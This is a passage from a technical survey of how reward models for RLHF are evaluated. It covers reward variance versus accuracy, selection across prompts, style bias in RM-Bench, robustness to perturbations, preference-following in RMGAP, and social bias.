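where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn at random from the policy. Unlike accuracy on a fixed benchmark, it depends on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's responses well and give another policy's responses almost equal scores.

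In an invented example, a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, each with probability 1/3. Their true quality scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average is 0.5.

| | Good response | Fair response | Poor response | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Model A's score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.0003 |
| Model B's score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.187 |

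The policy stores one adjustable number for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Each training step changes a response's number by the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With model A, the number for the good response rises by 0.007, and the policy's average quality increases from 0.500 to 0.502. With model B, that number rises by 0.2, and average quality increases to 0.547. The policy improves faster with model B, even though model B ranks the poor response above the fair one.

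Model A would be better for best-of-N sampling. Both models pick the good response when it is among the candidates, but if only fair and poor responses are available, model B picks a poor one. Model B is better for training the policy only because it gives the good response the highest score. If it gave the poor one the highest score, it would make the policy worse just as quickly.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise the policy's average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. For a simplified policy like the one in the example, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Training with the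 inaccurate model is fast because it scores one very good response much higher than all the others. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

### What normalization changes

Multiplying model A's scores by 25 would bring its reward variance close to model B's without changing its accuracy. If scale were the only issue, normalizing the scores could solve the problem. Razin and colleagues normalize every reward model in their experiments by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They calculate both over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts.

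Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number removes differences in overall scale but not in how the variation is distributed. A reward model may give high scores to all responses to easy prompts and low scores to all responses to hard ones, with only tiny gaps within each prompt. The division leaves those gaps just as small relative to the gaps between prompts. After this normalization, total variance is 1, so reward variance is roughly the share of the variation that lies within prompts.

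Razin and colleagues also tried dividing scores by the square root of the average variance within prompts, which gives all reward models the same average variance. Prompts with tiny gaps between scores still contribute little, and they report that the overall relationship persisted. Multiplying all scores by a larger number did not change the results in preliminary tests. One likely reason is that it also amplifies the random error from estimating each update from a few responses.

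Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually divides the scores for each prompt by their own standard deviation. With only two responses per prompt, this makes every gap between scores the same size, so only their order matters. Low reward variance should then slow training less, but a meaningless difference between two nearly equal responses gets as much weight as a clear difference.

### Experiments on reward variance

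In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other language models. They made a sixth from ArmoRM by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the RLOO algorithm. The table shows four of these reward models and ArmoRM.

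| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the imitations stopped improving the policy sooner, and over-optimization sometimes lowered true quality. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training continues.

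After half a pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, but this figure is strongly affected by the artificial model with shrunken scores, which had perfect accuracy but slow training. The average of accuracy and reward variance had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

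Those figures come from the most favorable of four similar experiments. In the other three, which used a smaller Pythia model and varied its earlier training or the true measure of quality, the correlation for reward variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. Reward variance predicted the increase in the reward model's own scores much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all four experiments. This fits the theory, which concerns how fast a policy can learn, while accuracy affects whether it learns the right thing. Each correlation rests on only six reward models.

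A second experiment used four publicly available reward models, none of them artificial. The table shows how much each reward model raised true quality for three starting policies.

| Reward model | First RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
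| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model differs from policy to policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest improvement for Llama-3.2-1B but the smallest for the Instruct version, even though its benchmark score was the same. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it never gave the largest improvement in true quality because it is less accurate. In a repeat of the experiment with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, so the training algorithm may matter too.

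Reward variance might explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models were good at best-of-N sampling and bad at PPO. If the models' scores varied little over the Tulu policy's responses, the models could still have picked the best of 16. Measuring reward variance for those 17 reward models would test this.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) applies the same kind of validation to individual users' preferences. It contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions from real users. Both responses in a pair are generally good, but the chosen one covers the points that matter to the particular user and the rejected one avoids them. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, gets between 72% and 76% right, depending on the subject.

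To check whether the scores predict performance in use, the researchers tested six reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. An LLM judge graded the results against each user's criteria. The table compares the benchmark with two earlier sets of personal preferences.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation, best-of-16 | Spearman correlation, PPO |
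|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark does better than the other two, and its lead is clearer on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But Ma and colleagues overstate this result when they call the benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a random ranking would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 about one time in four. The correlation is uncertain because there are only six models to rank. The researchers respond by showing that roughly 1,000 pairs per subject make each accuracy figure precise, but this does not reduce the uncertainty in the correlation.

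The judge also applied the same personal criteria that the researchers used to write the new benchmark's responses, which gives that benchmark an advantage over the other two. The experiment suggests that a test should match the qualities a developer cares about, but it is too small to show how well accuracy predicts training results.

### Whether accuracy is the wrong target

Malik and colleagues consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. A more radical view is that accuracy is the wrong target, because moderately accurate reward models sometimes train better policies than more accurate ones, and a perfectly accurate one can fail.

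High accuracy over all pairs is not strictly necessary for good results. The theorem describes an almost completely inaccurate reward model that still succeeds, and in the PPO experiment a reward model that scored 49.8 worked as well as one that scored 68.7. The theorem's reward model is unlikely in practice, because it has to get nearly everything wrong except the very best response. The real reward models with very low accuracy in these studies gave poor results.

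The case for abandoning accuracy is weaker. It depends heavily on the T5 study, whose graders were unreliable, and on a reward model that researchers built to be accurate and slow. The first RewardBench's negative result in the human-vote experiment comes from a problem with its items, since accuracy on other items was the best predictor there.

The evidence supports choosing a reward model by its accuracy for best-of-N sampling, provided that the test prompts and responses resemble those in use. For RLHF, a benchmark can rule out bad reward models, but small differences in accuracy among the good ones do little to predict which will train the best policy. A developer would do better to take several models that score well, preferably built from the same model as the policy, and compare them in short training runs.

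## What accuracy within a prompt leaves out

RewardBench 2 compares responses to one prompt at a time and counts how often the reward model scores the right one highest. This can miss a weakness for two reasons. First, the benchmark may lack the items that would reveal it. An English-only benchmark gives no evidence about Chinese, for example, but its builders could add Chinese prompts and compute accuracy as before. Second, the weakness may lie in a part of the scores that accuracy doesn't measure. More items won't reveal it then, and the builders need a different calculation.

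### Shifting all of a prompt's scores

Adding a number $c(x)$ to all of a reward model's scores for prompt $x$ doesn't change the gaps between them, even if the number differs from prompt to prompt. Every pairwise and best-of-4 result therefore stays the same, and training on pairs doesn't determine $c(x)$. In RLHF, the shift changes the average score by the same amount whatever the policy writes, so the optimal policy also stays the same.

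The shift matters when a developer chooses among responses to different prompts, such as when building a training set from the best 30% of a large pool. In this invented example, the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses out of four.

| Prompt | Response | True quality | Original score | Prompt 2 shifted by 1.2 | Prompt 2 shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 3.0 (kept) | 3.0 (kept) | 3.0 |
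| 1 | B | 3 | 2.0 (kept) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 (kept) | 4.0 (kept) |
| 2 | D | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 (kept) |
| Average quality of kept responses | | | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

All three sets of scores rank A above B and C above D, so pairwise accuracy is 100% for each. But with the largest shift, the developer keeps the two worst responses.

### Poolwise

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski introduced the Poolwise protocol in October 2026 to measure this kind of selection directly. The user supplies a pool of responses to many prompts, the reward model's scores, an outside measure of quality such as human ratings, and the number of responses to keep. Poolwise keeps the highest-scoring responses and averages their quality. It reports pairwise accuracy within prompts separately.

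Their main experiment uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models to predict the ratings of four responses per prompt. If response $j$ has score $r_j$, rating $h_j$ and error $e_j=r_j-h_j$, the average squared error for a prompt splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

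The first term depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating, so it determines the offset, which pairwise training does not. One version of the model was trained on both terms and another on the first term alone. A control version used both terms, but with the average ratings shuffled among prompts. All three had the same base model, training data, number of updates and random seeds.

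The researchers trained each version five times on 5,239 prompts and tested it on 1,123 others, keeping 30% of the responses.

| Model size | Accuracy with average ratings | Accuracy without them | Gain in selected quality from average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 points (0.050 to 0.139) |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 points (0.072 to 0.160) |

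At both sizes, the version with higher pairwise accuracy selected worse responses. The larger model without average ratings was 0.8 percentage points more accurate, but the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower. Shuffled averages gave no such benefit, so the gain comes from matching each prompt with its own average.

A gap of 0.118 is not trivial, because it is about a quarter to a third of how much six publicly available reward models improved on random selection on another 378 HelpSteer prompts. The responses those models selected had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

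The trained versions are separate networks, so they also rank some responses to the same prompt differently. To avoid this complication, the researchers ran a second experiment on the six public models. They took each score and subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This could not change accuracy, but the selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop. Half of its selection changed, and the responses that dropped out averaged a rating of 3.31, against 2.65 for their replacements. This model was trained only on pairs, so its loss did not require useful offsets, but it had evidently learned some.

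How much this matters in practice is less certain. The trained models were very small, and the result depends on how HelpSteer's annotators rated responses. Average ratings differ considerably between prompts in HelpSteer but hardly at all in its successor, HelpSteer2. The two datasets have different responses, annotators and rating procedures, and the researchers cannot tell which of these explains the difference. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2, the version with average ratings did better on both accuracy and selection, so the conflict between the two figures disappeared. Choosing among nine existing models by selection quality instead of accuracy gained only 0.04 points. In a preliminary test, the researchers also found no difference between language models fine-tuned on the better and worse selections.

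Still, the measure itself is flawed, because no number of same-prompt items can detect offsets. Items that compare responses to different prompts could detect them. In the example above, testing whether B scores higher than C would catch both shifts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt. Such items are hard to label, because it is often unclear whether a decent poem is better than a mediocre proof. Labeling responses as right or wrong, or rating them on a common scale, would make these comparisons possible.

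### Correctness and style in RM-Bench

A preference for long, well-formatted answers is easier to test for. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses in its usual detailed style, with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It then rewrote each one as detailed plain text and as a short summary. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs per prompt. The prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety.

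FsfairX made only two mistakes on the Chat section of the first RewardBench. The table shows how often it preferred the correct response in RM-Bench's chat domain.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct: detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Correct: detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

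When the correct answer was short and the incorrect one was detailed, FsfairX almost always scored the incorrect one higher. In RM-Bench, Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, Normal the average of those on it and Hard the average of those above it. FsfairX scores 93% on Easy, 72% on Normal and 19% on Hard.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest overall average in 2024, scored 46.6% on Hard across all domains, below the 50% expected from guessing. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that an experimental 8-billion-parameter model in their Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 93.5% on Hard, 96.9% on Normal and 97.6% on Easy. Their smallest model still did little better than guessing on Hard, at 54.8%.

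A higher Hard score alone does not show that a model has become better at detecting errors. A model that always chose the plainer response would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on the three splits, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but did not get better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for the earlier methods it tested.

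The evidence linking RM-Bench to training results comes from only four reward models. The researchers compared these models with the policies trained from them using PPO, on mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. They used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, and such choices can raise a correlation based on so few models.

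RM-Bench exposed a gap in benchmark coverage. It uses ordinary pairwise accuracy, and any other benchmark could also include pairs in which the better response is shorter or plainer.

### Confidence under small changes

Accuracy also stays the same when a reward model becomes less confident but still ranks the responses in the same order. Suppose a typo in the prompt reduces the gap between the chosen and rejected scores from 2.0 to 0.5. The Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better falls from 88% to 62%, but the pair counts as correct both times.

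*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses this probability as its measure of confidence. The method makes ten kinds of changes to each pair. Five affect the prompt, such as typing errors, odd spacing or an irrelevant web link. The other five affect the responses, such as synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting or translation into another language.

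For each type of change, they subtract each pair's confidence after the change from its confidence before. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the average, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times. If the change had no systematic effect, drops and rises would be equally likely, so the flipped data would often have an average as large as the real one. They also adjust for running ten tests per model.

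A study of 26 reward models on RM-Bench's chat items concluded that 21 were not reliable when the text was changed, for example by translation or synonym substitution. Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, while adding quotation marks and similar emphasis to the prompt did so in only two. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 table, had an effect size of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms. Some of the drop from synonyms may be justified, since swapping words can change the meaning of a response.

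To test whether these drops matter in training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with the changes added. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The policy trained on altered data won less often when the reward model's measured risk was higher, with a Spearman correlation of −0.88.

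This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Selecting models from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, and the PPO prompts came from the same benchmark that supplied the risk scores. The experiment compared each policy only with another trained with the same reward model, so it does not show which reward model produces the best policy. A simple drop in accuracy might also have predicted the results equally well.

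Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. If the model in the example multiplied all its scores by 10, its confidence would fall only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. Dividing by the standard deviation only partly corrects for this, so effect sizes are hard to compare between models with very different scales.

Part of this problem comes from missing test items. A benchmark can include misspelled prompts and translated responses and report accuracy on them, as *reWordBench* does with its altered inputs. But accuracy stays the same when a reward model becomes less confident and still ranks the responses in the same order, so adding items cannot reveal that change.

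### Following different preferences

Most benchmarks treat one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can rank responses differently when the request changes. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 1,097 items. For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same task, which differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the only suitable one.

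In one item, all four responses explain armed robbery. A terse, formal one suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

Each response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would score exactly 25% on best-of-4 accuracy and 50% on pairwise accuracy, however sensible that order was.

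Every prompt also has two paraphrases. A ranking is consistent if the reward model orders the four responses the same way under all three wordings. The table compares trained reward models with LLM judges, which either ranked the four responses together or scored them one at a time.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
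| Qwen3-235B, ranking together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The first two models are almost equal in both kinds of accuracy, but the judge changes its ranking far more often when the wording changes. The consistency test is strict, since even swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure. Still, a difference of over 40 points between almost equally accurate models is hard to dismiss.

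High consistency is not enough either, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent. Two DPO-trained policies that Zhou and Li used as reward models were consistent on 56% to 59% of prompts, about as often as the Skywork model, but their best-of-4 accuracy was only 30% to 31%.

The low accuracy on RMGAP points to a gap in coverage, because RMGAP uses the same best-of-4 measure as RewardBench 2 but different items. Accuracy does not measure consistency, because it averages over prompts and does not record whether the verdicts on related prompts agree. Benchmark builders can easily fix this by grouping the paraphrases and counting a success only if the model gets the whole group right.

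Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the items. Some people might find a second response equally suitable, so the best achievable score is probably below 100%. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score leads to better policies.

### Social bias

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first released in May 2026), Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models for social bias, which standard benchmarks barely cover. They examined five models in detail, all scoring between 83.2 and 95.0 on the first RewardBench, and ran the same tests on a wider pool of 27 models.

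One test used StereoSet, which gives each short context a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Both make sense, so a model without bias should prefer each about half the time. The results below are for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
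| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. All five models preferred the gender stereotype to some degree.

A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

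A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also end up preferring irrelevant text. Four of the models chose a relevant but stereotypical sentence over an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which avoided stereotypes the most, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56%. This fell to 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the result depends partly on the prompt's wording.

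The researchers then compared the bias results with scores on the first RewardBench, which were available for 24 models. Of these, 13 were dedicated reward models and 11 were policies trained with DPO.

| Measure | Correlation, all 24 models | Correlation, 13 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
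| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Models with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes. The size of the gender bias on WinoGender also had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.09 across all 24 models). The correlations for race and religion vanish among models built on the same family of base models, so the base model probably explains them better than the benchmark score does. The study also used the first RewardBench, where the top scores are close together, and RewardBench 2 might give different correlations.

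Missing test items explain most of what the study found. Benchmark builders could add StereoSet pairs with the anti-stereotypical response as the chosen one, or pairs that test relevance, and report accuracy for each type of stereotype so that the biases cannot cancel out. WinoGender differs because neither pronoun is correct, so the ideal result is 50%, not 100%. But a model that always preferred "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses would also score 50% if the two occupations were equally common. Detecting this bias requires results for each occupation and, ideally, the size of the score gaps, which accuracy discards.

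New items also need careful wording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B on pairs about everyday morality. The model gave the acceptable action the higher score only 39.4% of the time with the study's standard prompt, but 99.6% of the time with a prompt that stated the task explicitly.
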